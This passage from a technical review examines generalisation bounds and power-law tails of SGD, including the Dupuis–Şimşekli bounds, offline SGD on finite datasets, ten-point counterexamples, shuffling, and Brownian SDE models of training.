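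A short calculation shows that $\sigma_1^\alpha/K_{\alpha,d}$ equals the variance that jumps shorter than $R$ add to each parameter per unit of time. The proof discards $J(r)$ for $r>R$, so longer jumps do not improve the bound. A process without those jumps would have no power-law tail, but the same argument would give it the same constant if it satisfied the corresponding assumption. So, as with the Hausdorff dimension, $\alpha$ enters the bound through the short jumps.

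Heavy-tailed noise isn't necessary for a bound of this kind. If the SDE also contains Brownian noise $\sqrt2\,\sigma_2\,dB_t$, a simpler result replaces $K_{\alpha,d}/\sigma_1^\alpha$ with $1/(4\sigma_2^2)$ and needs no $R$. For $d=80{,}000$, $\sigma_1=0.01$, $\alpha=1.8$ and $R=5.6$, Brownian noise with $\sigma_2=0.007$ gives an equally good bound.

The theorem also requires the expected squared gradient to be finite. If $W_t$ has infinite variance, the gradient must grow more slowly than $\|w\|$, which excludes least squares. A linear classifier with cross-entropy loss meets this requirement because its gradient is bounded. A two-layer ReLU network probably does not, because after a large jump it still misclassifies some training images, and the gradient from those images grows in proportion to the weights. The expectation would then be infinite, although any simulation returns a finite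 sum.

### When heavier tails tighten the bound

For large $d$, the ratio $\Gamma(\frac{d+\alpha}2)/\Gamma(\frac d2)$ is close to $(d/2)^{\alpha/2}$. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{K_{\alpha,d}}{\sigma_1^\alpha}\approx P_\alpha\,\frac d{R^2}\left(\frac{\sigma_1\sqrt d}R\right)^{-\alpha},\qquad P_\alpha=\frac{(2-\alpha)\,\Gamma(1-\frac\alpha2)}{\alpha2^{\alpha/2}}.$$

The factor $P_\alpha$ falls only from about 1.25 to 0.5 as $\alpha$ rises from 1 to 2, so most of the dependence on $\alpha$ comes from the power of $\sigma_1\sqrt d/R$. If this ratio is well below 1, reducing $\alpha$ makes the power smaller, so heavier tails tighten the bound, but if it is above 1, they loosen it. Dupuis and Şimşekli describe this change as a phase transition.

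The switch depends on how $R$ compares with the typical length of the noise over one unit of time, which is of order $\sigma_1\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions. When this length is much shorter than $R$, heavier tails add jumps that are longer than usual but still shorter than $R$, so they count. When it is longer than $R$, heavier tails mean fewer jumps are short enough to count.

The table gives the square root of this coefficient relative to its value for Gaussian noise, with the gradients held fixed.

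| $\sigma_1\sqrt d/R$ | $\alpha=1.8$ | $\alpha=1.6$ | $\alpha=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 1.43 | 2.17 |

Because of $P_\alpha$, the switch happens somewhat below 1. Equating the coefficients at $\alpha=1$ and $\alpha=2$ puts it at $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Between $\alpha=1.6$ and $\alpha=2$, the range in the experiments, it is about 0.50.

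The result also depends on how equal noise strength is defined. The comparison fixes $\sigma_1$, the scale of the noise over one unit of time. A step size of 0.01 gives 100 steps per unit, and the noise in each step has scale $\eta^{1/\alpha}\sigma_1$. For $\sigma_1=0.01$ this is 0.001 at $\alpha=2$ and 0.00056 at $\alpha=1.6$. If the scale per step is fixed instead, that smaller scale replaces $\sigma_1$ in the ratio, and heavier tails tighten the bound even for much larger networks. Fixing the scale per step had the opposite effect on the stability bound for least squares, because the added noise caused the whole gap in that setting. Here, noise makes it harder to infer the data from the parameters, and stronger noise always lowers the bound if the gradients stay the same.

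### Dependence on the number of parameters

The stability bound in *Algorithmic Stability of Heavy-Tailed SGD with General Loss Functions* scales as $d^{(1+\alpha)/2}/n$, while the new one scales as $\sqrt{d^{1-\alpha/2}/n}$. With 100,000 parameters, 60,000 data points and $\alpha=1.8$, the first expression is about 167 and the second about 0.007, ignoring all other factors. As $\alpha$ approaches 2, the explicit dependence on $d$ disappears from the new bound, as in known results for Brownian noise.

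Much of this difference comes from the stability proof's loose estimate of the parameters' average length. If the proof used the true growth of that length for a quadratic loss, the stability expression would be $\sqrt d/n$, or about 0.005.

The omitted factors also affect the bound. At $\sigma_1=0.01$ and $\alpha=1.8$, dividing by $\sigma_1^{\alpha/2}$ multiplies the new bound by 63. The squared gradients may also grow with $d$, since noise in more directions moves the parameters further from a minimum.

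### Experiments with injected noise

Dupuis and Şimşekli trained two-layer ReLU networks on a random 10% of MNIST, or 6,000 images. They ran each network for 10,000 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001. Each step used the gradient over the whole training set plus simulated stable noise. They used ten values of $\alpha$ from 1.6 to 2, ten widths from 40 to 200 neurons and ten random seeds. The networks had about 32,000 to 159,000 parameters.

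The experiments deliberately use full-batch gradients because minibatches might produce heavy tails of their own, and nobody knows how these would interact with the injected noise. This isolates the effect of $\alpha$ much better than varying the step size or batch size does, but it doesn't test SGD's own noise.

For each width, they computed Kendall's rank correlation between $\alpha$ and the gap in accuracy. It was positive for the smaller networks, so heavier tails went with smaller gaps, and became negative above about 80,000 parameters. The direction of this change agrees with the prediction. The theory leaves $R$ free, so the position of the switch can be used to estimate $R$. With $\sigma_1=0.01$, $\sigma_1\sqrt d$ is about 2.8 at the switch. A threshold of 1 gives $R\approx2.8$, one of 0.40 gives $R\approx7.1$, and one of 0.50, which applies to the range of $\alpha$ they tested, gives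 $R\approx5.6$.

At $R=5.6$ the predicted effect is small. Reducing $\alpha$ from 2 to 1.6 lowers the coefficient's contribution to the bound by 9% for the smallest network and raises it by 7% for the largest. A rank correlation shows only the direction of an effect, so it cannot confirm these sizes.

Dupuis and Şimşekli also calculated the bound from measured gradients and compared it with the gap. At $R=1$ the two correlated well within each value of $\alpha$. The correlation across all runs improved for $R$ between 3 and 7 and became almost perfect at $R=15$. But by the coefficient alone, $R=15$ would put the switch beyond 350,000 parameters under any of the three thresholds, and the largest network had fewer than half that many. Changes in the gradients with $\alpha$ might explain the mismatch. If they don't, the value of $R$ that best fits the gaps is inconsistent with the switch that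 was supposed to determine it.

The estimate of $R$ also changes from task to task, and was about 11 for a two-layer network on FashionMNIST. For a linear classifier on MNIST, they varied $\sigma_1$ instead of $d$ and found a switch at about 0.3, which gives $R\approx26$. The correlation weakened again at the lowest noise levels, and they suggest the noise there was too small for the theory to apply.

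In another test they fitted the growth of the gap with $d$. The bound predicts growth like $d^{1/2-\alpha/4}$, so the fitted slope gives an estimate of $\alpha$. These estimates rose with the true $\alpha$ but were too low by a roughly constant amount, which means the gap grew faster with $d$ than the explicit formula predicts. Gradients that grow with $d$ could explain this, as could an $R$ that changes with the network's width.

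They averaged the gap over the last 2,000 steps after discarding the highest 15% of the values, because jumps briefly produced much larger gaps. This makes the measurements less noisy but reduces the influence of large jumps, whereas the theorem bounds the ordinary average.

In one side experiment that did use minibatches, with five-layer networks trained on all of MNIST, the bound still correlated well with the gap at several batch sizes, but the theory does not predict how the gap changes with batch size. In a small test with a convolutional network on two classes of CIFAR-10, the gaps were between about 1.5 and 3.5 percentage points. The plotted bounds were between about 100 and 220, so they are vacuous even if the units are per cent.

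### Growth with training time

The integral of squared gradients never decreases, so the bound gets worse as training continues. For a network with 80,000 parameters, $\alpha=1.8$, $R=5.6$ and the settings above, the gradient term is below 1 only if the squared gradient averages less than about 0.012 over the 10,000 steps.

The starting point can add even more to the bound. In the Gaussian limit, the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.32, while a common initialisation for a layer with 784 inputs uses about 0.05. With 80,000 independent Gaussian weights, $\Lambda$ is then about 109,000, which alone puts the bound at 4.3. Starting from the prior would make $\Lambda$ zero, but the initial weights would be six times as large. Dupuis and Şimşekli left this term out of the bounds they plotted.

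For Brownian noise, a logarithmic Sobolev inequality controls how the bound grows with time. It guarantees that the noise reduces the KL divergence at a rate proportional to its current value, so the effect of old gradients fades exponentially. A similar inequality exists for stable distributions, but it compares $v(w+z)$ with $v(w)$ using an asymmetric measure of difference, and the proof requires the two arguments in the opposite order.

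Dupuis and Şimşekli avoid this by replacing the KL divergence with a squared measure, for which the order doesn't matter. In their bound, the influence of earlier gradients decays exponentially, and the bound covers a single random draw of the parameters instead of their average. However, it weights the squared gradients by $v_t^2$, the squared ratio of two densities that nobody can calculate for a real network.

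They also state the bound that would follow if the missing inequality held. It would discount earlier gradients exponentially at a rate of $\alpha\lambda/2$, but with twice the constant $K_{\alpha,d}$. At $\alpha=1.8$ and a weight decay of 0.001, discounting would reduce the total weight on the gradients by only about 4% over 100 units of time. Doubling the constant would outweigh that reduction, so the bound would be tighter than the one without discounting only for much longer runs or stronger weight decay.

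### Later bounds for discrete steps

Work since 2024 has made more progress on time and discrete steps than on heavy tails. Dang and colleagues studied SGD with momentum and injected stable noise, and bounded the error from replacing the SDE with discrete steps. Their bound does not grow with training time. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) drops the injected noise and analyses the algorithm directly, without assuming dissipativity. It uses on-average model stability, a weaker requirement than uniform stability. As a result, the loss need not be Lipschitz, and the bound depends on the training errors along the path, so it can be tighter for a run that fits the data well.

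*Generalization Bounds for Markov Algorithms through Entropy Flow Computations* (Dupuis, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor. It extends the method to any algorithm whose next step depends only on its current parameters, the dataset and fresh randomness, including offline SGD with a constant step size. To get an equation in continuous time, the paper lets the steps happen at random moments, one per unit of time on average. At time 10,000, the number of completed steps has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100, and the bound applies to the gap averaged over this random number of steps. If the distribution of SGD's parameters converges, the difference between this average and the gap after exactly the mean number of steps goes to zero as time increases.

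One result covers SGD with weight decay $\lambda$ and gradients of norm at most $G$, after Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the final parameters. Weight decay makes the influence of old gradients shrink exponentially, so the bound does not grow with training time. In the worst case, the gradients contribute $(G/\lambda\sigma)^2$ to the divergence. For $G=1$, $\lambda=0.001$ and 60,000 data points, the bound is below 1 only if $\sigma$ exceeds about 4, and that much noise would make an ordinary network useless. Smaller gradients late in training tighten the bound. However, it applies to the noisy parameters, so a bound for the original ones must also include the difference between the two generalisation gaps.

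Another result holds without added noise, but it assumes that SGD's parameters have a smooth density and that the slope of the density's logarithm grows at most linearly with distance. Dupuis and colleagues interpret this as requiring that SGD does not collapse too quickly onto a singular distribution, such as a single point. The constants in the condition are unknown.

Neither result for SGD contains a tail index. The first confines the parameters to a ball, so they cannot have a power-law tail before the Gaussian noise is added. The second uses a Gaussian prior, and any distribution with infinite variance has infinite KL divergence from a Gaussian.

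## What remains of heavy tails when the dataset is finite

The generalisation bounds assume exact heavy tails, but ordinary training uses offline SGD, which reuses a finite dataset. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues proved that offline SGD has approximate heavy tails, and that the approximation improves as the dataset grows. But offline SGD can also have an exact power-law tail, even with ten data points, depending on the step size and how it picks its batches.

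### Approximate tails

Theorem 3 of their paper is about least squares with Gaussian inputs. Let $w_\infty$ have the stationary distribution of online SGD, with tail probability close to $ct^{-\alpha}$ and $\alpha>1$, and let $w_\infty^{(n)}$ have the stationary distribution of offline SGD on $n$ points. Offline SGD here draws a fresh random batch from the same $n$ points at every step. Leaving out an arbitrarily small correction to $c$, the theorem states that for all large enough $t$,

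$$\frac{c}{(2t)^\alpha}-\frac{C}{t\sqrt n}\;\le\;\mathbb{P}\big(\|w_\infty^{(n)}\|>t\big)\;\le\;\frac{2^\alpha c}{t^\alpha}+\frac{2C}{t\sqrt n}.$$

This holds with probability at least $1-\gamma-\epsilon_n$ over the dataset. The constant $C$ grows slowly as $\gamma$ shrinks, and $\epsilon_n$ is the probability that offline SGD does not settle into a stationary distribution with a finite moment of some order above 1.

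Theorem 5 covers a batch size of one and losses that are strongly convex at every data point. It also requires that replacing a data point $z$ by $z'$ changes the gradient by at most a constant times $(\|w\|+1)\|z-z'\|$. The power laws now come from Hodgkinson and Mahoney's two exponents $\beta\le\alpha$, with $\beta>1$. For any small $\epsilon>0$,

$$\frac{c_\alpha}{(2t)^{\alpha+\epsilon}}-\frac{C}{t}\,\mathbf W_1(\mu,\mu_n)\;\le\;\mathbb{P}\big(\|w_\infty^{(n)}\|>t\big)\;\le\;\frac{2^{\beta-\epsilon}c_\beta}{t^{\beta-\epsilon}}+\frac{2C}{t}\,\mathbf W_1(\mu,\mu_n),$$

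where $\mathbf W_1(\mu,\mu_n)$ is the Wasserstein distance between the data distribution and the dataset. The lower half has a gap in its proof. Hodgkinson and Mahoney guarantee their lower power law only at some arbitrarily large values of $t$, but the proof uses it at all of them.

Both proofs compare an online run with an offline run that starts from the same parameters. At each step they pair the two runs' random batches so that the batches are as similar as possible on average, and this average difference is a Wasserstein distance. A step adds a new discrepancy between the runs, proportional to $\eta$, to the difference between the batches and to one plus the size of the parameters. Later steps shrink old discrepancies by an average factor $\delta<1$. For least squares, $\delta=\mathbb{E}\|I-\eta A\|$. Adding up the geometric series gives

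$$\mathbf W_1(\pi,\pi_n)\le\frac{c_0\,\eta}{1-\delta}\,\mathbf W_p(\mu_{A,B},\mu^{(n)}_{A,B}),$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_n$ are the two stationary distributions, $\mu_{A,B}$ and $\mu^{(n)}_{A,B}$ are the distributions of the random matrix $A$ and vector $B$ in an online and an offline step, and $c_0$ depends on a moment of the offline parameters.

The second half of the proof uses this distance to compare the tails. The distance $\mathbf W_1(\pi,\pi_n)$ is at least the area between the two tail probabilities, plotted as functions of the threshold. Between $t$ and $2t$, the online probability is at least about $c/(2t)^\alpha$, and the offline probability is at most its value at $t$. The area is therefore at least $t$ times the difference between these two bounds, and dividing by $t$ gives the lower bound.

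### Where the approximation says something

The division by $t$ limits what the theorem can say. Moving a probability $p$ over a distance $t$ costs $pt$, so two distributions at Wasserstein distance $W$ can differ by $W/t$ in their probability of exceeding $t$. For large $t$ that is far more than $t^{-\alpha}$. If all constants are 1, the lower bound is positive only for

$$t<(\sqrt n)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

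With 10,000 data points, this limit is 10,000 at $\alpha=1.5$, 100 at $\alpha=2$ and 10 at $\alpha=3$. A hundred times as much data raises the limit at $\alpha=3$ to about 32. The theorem allows a distribution that follows the power law up to the limit and has no mass beyond it. It also allows a distribution with a heavier tail than online SGD, because the upper bound falls only like $1/t$ beyond the limit.

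The rate $1/\sqrt n$ is also doubtful. The proof assumes that, in any dimension, the Wasserstein distance between a Gaussian and $n$ samples from it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. This is false in more than two dimensions. Balls of radius $r$ around $n$ points fill a volume of order $nr^d$, so if $r$ is well below $n^{-1/d}$, most of the probability lies further than $r$ from every sample. The distance therefore shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$. For $d=100$, going from 10,000 points to a million reduces $n^{-1/d}$ by less than 5%, whereas $1/\sqrt n$ falls tenfold.

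The batch must also be at least as large as the number of parameters, because otherwise some direction receives no gradient and $\delta<1$ is impossible. The paper defines $\alpha$ by $\mathbb{E}\|I-\eta A\|^\alpha=1$, which is generally wrong when there is more than one parameter. For Gaussian inputs, Damek and Mentemeier give the correct equation, $\mathbb{E}\|(I-\eta A)e\|^\alpha=1$ for any fixed unit vector $e$. This equation can be solved numerically, although Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues thought nobody could compute the true index even for linear regression.

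### Ten data points with an exact power law

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues ruled out exact heavy tails for offline SGD, in general, on the grounds that its moments of every order can be bounded. They cite *Accelerated Linear Convergence of Stochastic Momentum Methods in Wasserstein Distances* (Can, Gürbüzbalaban and Zhu, 2019) for this. That paper studies momentum methods whose gradient noise is either independent of the parameters or has a variance below a fixed limit everywhere. It also treats parameters confined to a bounded set. Minibatch noise in least squares meets neither noise condition, because it grows with the distance from the minimum. Can and colleagues distinguish their setting from earlier work on least squares with multiplicative noise.

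A small example shows what can happen without those conditions. The model has one parameter, and the dataset has ten points, nine with $a^2=1$ and one outlier with $a^2=8.4$. No single parameter value fits all the targets exactly. SGD draws one point at a time, with replacement, and uses a step size of $\eta=0.5$. This is well below 1.15, the limit up to which full gradient descent is stable on this dataset.

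A step on an ordinary point multiplies the distance from the minimum by 0.5, and a step on the outlier multiplies it by −3.2, apart from the additive noise. The average of $\log|M|$ is about −0.51, so SGD settles into a stationary distribution. The mean squared factor is

$$0.9\times0.5^2+0.1\times3.2^2=1.249,$$

which is above 1, so the variance is infinite. The Kesten–Goldie theorem gives the tail index as the solution of

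$$0.9\times0.5^\alpha+0.1\times3.2^\alpha=1,$$

which is $\alpha\approx1.70$. The lattice condition holds because $\log3.2/\log2$ is irrational. The tail is therefore an exact power law.

After $k$ steps from a fixed start, the parameter takes at most $10^k$ values. As with Gaussian inputs, the power law comes from runs of expanding steps. Three outlier draws in a row have probability 1 in 1,000 and multiply the distance by about 33. The stationary distribution includes runs of every length.

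The claim about bounded moments is correct for small step sizes. If $\eta<2/8.4\approx0.238$, every factor has absolute value below 1 and the parameter stays in a bounded interval. Above that value the tail index is finite, and the variance becomes infinite at about $\eta=0.437$.

What excluded finite datasets from the earlier theory was an assumption about the data. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues required inputs with a continuous distribution, but the Kesten–Goldie theorem doesn't need one. With one parameter and a batch size of one, offline SGD has its own tail index $\alpha_n$, which solves

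$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n|1-\eta a_i^2|^{\alpha_n}=1.$$

As the dataset grows, the average on the left approaches the expectation for online SGD, so $\alpha_n$ approaches $\alpha$. For Gaussian inputs and $\eta=0.5$, $\alpha$ is 2.90. A rough standard-error calculation suggests that $\alpha_n$ varies by about 0.1 between datasets of 10,000 points.

A power law at $\eta=0.5$ requires at least one input larger than 2 in absolute value. About 37% of datasets with ten Gaussian inputs contain one, compared with 99% of datasets with a hundred. So larger datasets tend to produce heavier tails, as Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues concluded, but in this case the change is from no tail to an exact power law.

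### Shuffling the data

Practitioners usually shuffle the dataset and go through it once per epoch, rather than drawing points with replacement. In the ten-point example, every epoch contains nine factors of 0.5 and one of −3.2, and their product is −0.00625 in any order. Because this product is below 1 in magnitude and the additive part of an epoch takes finitely many values, the parameter stays bounded and the power law disappears. The outlier can occur at most twice in a row, at the end of one epoch and the start of the next.

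For any dataset, with one parameter and a batch size of one, shuffling removes the heavy tail whenever SGD with replacement has a stationary distribution. The factor for an epoch is $\prod_i|1-\eta a_i^2|$, which is below 1 exactly when the average of $\log|1-\eta a_i^2|$ is negative. This is also the condition for the stationary distribution to exist. With larger batches, the product depends on which points share a batch, so it is random again.

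With several parameters, the factors are matrices and their order matters. A heavy tail can then remain even with shuffling. One example has two parameters, $\eta=1$, a batch size of one and four data points. One point has input $(\sqrt5,0)$ and target 0. The other three share the input $(2,-1)/\sqrt5$ and have targets −1, 0 and 1. Full-batch gradient descent is stable at this step size.

A step on any of the three similar points puts the parameters on one of three parallel lines and preserves their position along the line. If SGD then takes a single step on the first point before returning to the others, the old position has no further effect. But two steps in a row on the first point multiply the position by 4, apart from a bounded shift. With shuffling, this happens only if the first point comes last in one epoch and first in the next, which has probability 1/16. Each further fourfold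 increase therefore has probability 1/16 and multiplies the squared distance by 16. Runs of increases of every length contribute about equally to the mean squared distance, so that mean is infinite.

The finite-data theories discussed here all assume that SGD draws each batch independently of the previous ones. The usual training loop shuffles the data instead, so the tail indices from these theories do not carry over directly to it.

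### When a finite dataset gives a tail in higher dimensions

When SGD samples with replacement and uses a batch size of one, the largest input determines whether the tails are heavy, in any dimension. As in the earlier discussion of least squares, a step on input $a$ stretches some distances only if $\eta\|a\|^2>2$. If no data point meets this condition, no step stretches any distance, and any block of steps whose inputs span the whole space shrinks every distance. Every moment of the stationary distribution is then finite.

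Now suppose that one point $a_i$ does meet it. SGD draws this point $k$ times in a row with probability $n^{-k}$, which multiplies the distance along $a_i$ by $(\eta\|a_i\|^2-1)^k$. Unless some parameter vector fits all the data, moments of high enough order are infinite, and the tail index satisfies

$$\alpha\le\frac{\log n}{\log(\eta\|a_i\|^2-1)}.$$

In the ten-point example, this limit is 1.98 and the true value is 1.70. For a single outlier with $\eta\|a_i\|^2=10$ among 50,000 points, the limit is 4.9. The limit rises with $\log n$ because an outlier in a larger dataset is less likely to be drawn several times in a row.

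Damek and Mentemeier supply the exact law for a finite dataset, under the conditions on the random matrices described earlier. For a batch size of one, these include that $\eta\|a_i\|^2$ never equals 1, since the matrix for that point would not be invertible. The tail index then comes from the equation $k(\alpha)=1$, where

$$k(s)=\lim_{m\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}\|A_m\cdots A_1\|^s\big)^{1/m}$$

and $A_1,A_2,\dots$ are independent copies of $I-\eta A$. The theorem also says where the extreme values lie. As $t$ grows, the direction of the deviations longer than $t$ settles into a fixed distribution. For Gaussian inputs all directions are equally likely. For a finite dataset with one large outlier, most of them should lie close to the outlier's direction.

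None of this applies if the model fits the data exactly, as large networks often do. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien (2024), in *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that in this case their Brownian model of training converges, at small step sizes, to the exact fit nearest to the starting point. With a Gaussian initialisation, the final parameters therefore have a Gaussian distribution over repeated runs.

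### The experiments on offline SGD

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues first ran linear regression with one parameter for 1,000 steps. Online SGD with a large step size had clearly non-Gaussian tails, and the tails of offline SGD became heavier as $n$ grew. This agrees with the calculation above, since a larger dataset is more likely to contain an input that makes SGD overshoot.

They then used 100 parameters, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.01, batch sizes from 1 to 20 and up to 500 data points. They ran every setting 1,600 times and estimated $\alpha$ for online and offline SGD. The difference between the two estimates shrank as the number of data points $n$ grew, for all step sizes and batch sizes.

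These settings are a poor test of power laws. The squared length of a 100-dimensional Gaussian input is around 100 and practically never reaches 200, so at $\eta\le0.01$ no offline step increases any distance. Offline SGD therefore has no power-law tail in this experiment. Online SGD has one in principle, but its variance is finite, because the threshold for infinite variance is about 0.02 at a batch size of one and higher for larger batches. The estimator returns values close to 2 for averages of such iterates, whatever their true index. Also, with 100 points or fewer, some parameter vector fits all the data exactly. The shrinking difference shows that the two distributions become more alike, as the Wasserstein result predicts, but it does not show that they share a tail index.

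They trained a fully connected network with three layers of 128 neurons, LeNet (60,000 parameters) and AlexNet (62.3 million parameters) on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each run took 10,000 steps, with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, batch sizes of 1 to 10, and 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the training data. In each layer, the estimate from part of the data correlated strongly with the estimate from the full dataset. The estimates also correlated with $\eta/b$, but the form of the relationship differed between layers.

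The full dataset stood in for infinite data here, but it is also finite. Many of the runs hardly reused their data. A quarter of MNIST is 15,000 images, so 10,000 steps don't complete a single pass with a batch size of one, and make fewer than seven passes with a batch size of ten. The estimates might therefore agree because all the runs were close to online SGD.

### Brownian models of SGD on a fixed dataset

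Two papers from 2024 derive tails for a fixed dataset by replacing the minibatch noise with Brownian noise that grows with the distance from the minimum. Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien match the covariance of the minibatch noise exactly, including the directions in which it is zero. They prove that if no exact fit exists and $n\ge2d$, then for every fixed step size below $1/(3R^2)$, where $R$ is the length of the largest input, the stationary distribution has an infinite moment. At any finite time, all the moments are finite.

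But real SGD with a batch size of one has no power-law tail in that range. If $\eta<1/(3R^2)$, then $\eta\|a\|^2$ is below 1/3 for every data point, well below 2, where steps begin to stretch distances. The model has a tail because Brownian noise is unbounded, which gives some chance of growth by any factor over any period, whereas a real step can only apply one of $n$ fixed factors.

The other paper is Jiao and Keller-Ressel (2024), in *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent*. Homogenised SGD simplifies the covariance of the noise further, to the loss times the Hessian, up to a constant. In return, the tail index has explicit limits. Without weight decay, if $h_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian and $T$ is the sum of all its eigenvalues, then for small enough step sizes

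$$1+\frac{2b}{\eta h_1}-\frac{T-h_1}{h_1}\;\le\;\alpha\;\le\;1+\frac{2b}{\eta h_1}.$$

The upper limit comes from comparing each coordinate with a Pearson diffusion, a one-dimensional process whose stationary distribution is a possibly skewed version of Student's t-distribution. The two limits are equal when there is only one parameter.

The table applies both models to the ten-point example.

| Step size | Outlier's factor | Tail index of SGD | SDE with exact covariance | Homogenised SGD |
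|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.75 | none (bounded) | 24.5 | 39 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | none (bounded) | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | −1.52 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | −2.36 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | −3.2 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Both models predict power laws where SGD has none. They also predict finite variance at $\eta=0.5$, where the true variance is infinite. Homogenised SGD captures almost none of the outlier's effect, because its formula depends only on the average of $a^2$, not on how much $a^2$ varies between points.

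Jiao and Keller-Ressel tested their bounds on the tail index using synthetic Gaussian data, 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, and random features computed from those images. They ran SGD 1,000 times in each case, from different starting points. The predicted indices lay between 2.5 and 3.6, which implies finite variance in all three cases. A t-distribution fitted the results better than an α-stable one, which greatly exaggerated the tails. They argue that these results refute the claim that a Brownian SDE cannot represent heavy-tailed SGD. They are right that Brownian noise can produce heavy tails, but the fits are weaker evidence that a Brownian SDE describes SGD correctly. Their statistical tests appear to have compared samples of only ten values each, since all the test statistics are multiples of 0.1 and the p-values match that sample size.

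In the synthetic case, the predicted index of about 3.6 can't describe the stationary distribution of real SGD. By the paper's figures, the squared length of an input averaged about 54. At the step size of 0.015, an input can stretch distances only if its squared length is above 133, and none should have come close to that. The runs were probably also too short to show the stationary distribution. After 1,000 steps, the distance from the minimum had shrunk by less than a quarter in most directions, so the results still depended on the random starting points.

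The two limits were close partly because of how the data were scaled. Rescaling every input to lie between 0 and 1, without subtracting the mean, gave all the inputs a large common component, so one eigenvalue dominated the Hessian. If the Hessian had 200 equal eigenvalues instead, $(T-h_1)/h_1$ would be 199 and the lower limit would be far below the upper one.

### Step-size decay, clipping and early stopping

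Real training rarely runs at one step size until it is stationary. Suppose the ten-point run has reached its stationary distribution at $\eta=0.5$ and the step size then drops to 0.1. The factors become 0.9 and 0.16, so they no longer amplify the iterate. After any fixed number of further steps the tail index is still 1.70, because multiplying a power-law variable by bounded factors doesn't change its exponent. But each step multiplies the constant $c$ by about 0.76, so after 100 steps it is about a trillion times smaller, and the tail is too faint for any experiment to detect.

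If the step size keeps shrinking, the spread itself vanishes. In the continuous-time model of Schertzer and Pillaud-Vivien, a step size that decays like $t^{-p}$ with $p>1$ makes the mean squared distance from the least-squares solution fall at least as fast as $t^{-(p-1)}$, up to a constant. Time in this model is the sum of the step sizes so far, so $p=2$ corresponds to a step size that decays like $k^{-2/3}$ in the number of steps $k$.

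Averaging the iterates is a less complete remedy. Long sums of iterates are approximately α-stable when $\alpha<2$, so averaging 10,000 iterates in the ten-point example reduces the typical error by a factor of about 44 rather than the usual 100 or so, ignoring constants.

Clipping removes the mechanism that produces heavy tails, because it limits the length of steps that would otherwise grow in proportion to the distance when far from the minimum. With one parameter and a finite dataset, each data point has its own best parameter value. Once $w$ lies beyond all of these values, every step points back towards them, so $w$ can never end up more than one clipped step outside their range. With several parameters and inputs that span the space, the tail is at most exponential, because clipped steps are bounded and still move the parameters inwards on average.

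Early stopping gives only limited protection against heavy tails. The tail after $k$ steps is lighter than the stationary one, but the constant in Damek and Mentemeier's bound on it grows exponentially with $k$. In the ten-point example, a typical excursion to a large distance grows by a factor of about 1.9 per step, so the power law should extend to distances of order 100,000 after only 20 steps. Avoiding it would mean stopping after hardly any training. Early stopping has more effect in problems where expanding steps are rarer or weaker, because the tail takes longer to form.

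### Can a generalisation bound use approximate tails?

None of the earlier bounds takes an approximate power law as its input. The stability and Fokker–Planck bounds apply to models with added noise that is exactly stable, and the fractal bounds depend on small jumps rather than the tail. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues suggest lower-tail exponents as a possible link to the bounds, but these exponents describe the shortest steps, while the approximation theorem describes large parameter values.

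The compressibility argument looks easiest to adapt. The largest of $d$ independent power-law weights is of order $d^{1/\alpha}$. For ten million weights and $\alpha=1.5$, this is about 46,000, so cutting off the power law well beyond that size would make almost no difference. If all constants equalled 1, Theorem 3 would be informative up to that size with about 46,000 data points. But the theorem describes the length of a regression model's parameter vector over repeated runs. The compressibility argument requires many nearly independent power-law weights within one network, and nobody has proved that offline SGD produces them.

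The Wasserstein result does lead to a generalisation bound of its own, without any assumption about exact tails. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant $K$. The online stationary distribution $\pi$ does not depend on the dataset, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly. Switching from $\pi$ to the offline distribution $\pi_n$ changes the average gap by at most $2K\,\mathbf W_1(\pi,\pi_n)$. With probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the dataset,

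$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi_n}\big[L(w)-\hat L_S(w)\big]\le2K\,\mathbf W_1(\pi,\pi_n)+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{2n}}.$$

This result applies to offline SGD itself, without added noise or an SDE. In high dimensions, the result is practically useless if one bounds $\mathbf W_1(\pi,\pi_n)$ through the distance between the dataset and the data distribution, because that distance shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/d}$.

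Even with one parameter, the bound on $\mathbf W_1(\pi,\pi_n)$ gets larger as the tails get heavier. It contains the factor $\eta/(1-\delta)$, and $\delta$ reaches 1 exactly when $\alpha$ falls to 1. For standard Gaussian inputs and a batch size of one, this factor is about 2.1 at $\eta=0.5$, where $\alpha=2.9$, and about 31 at $\eta=1$, where $\alpha$ is only slightly above 1.
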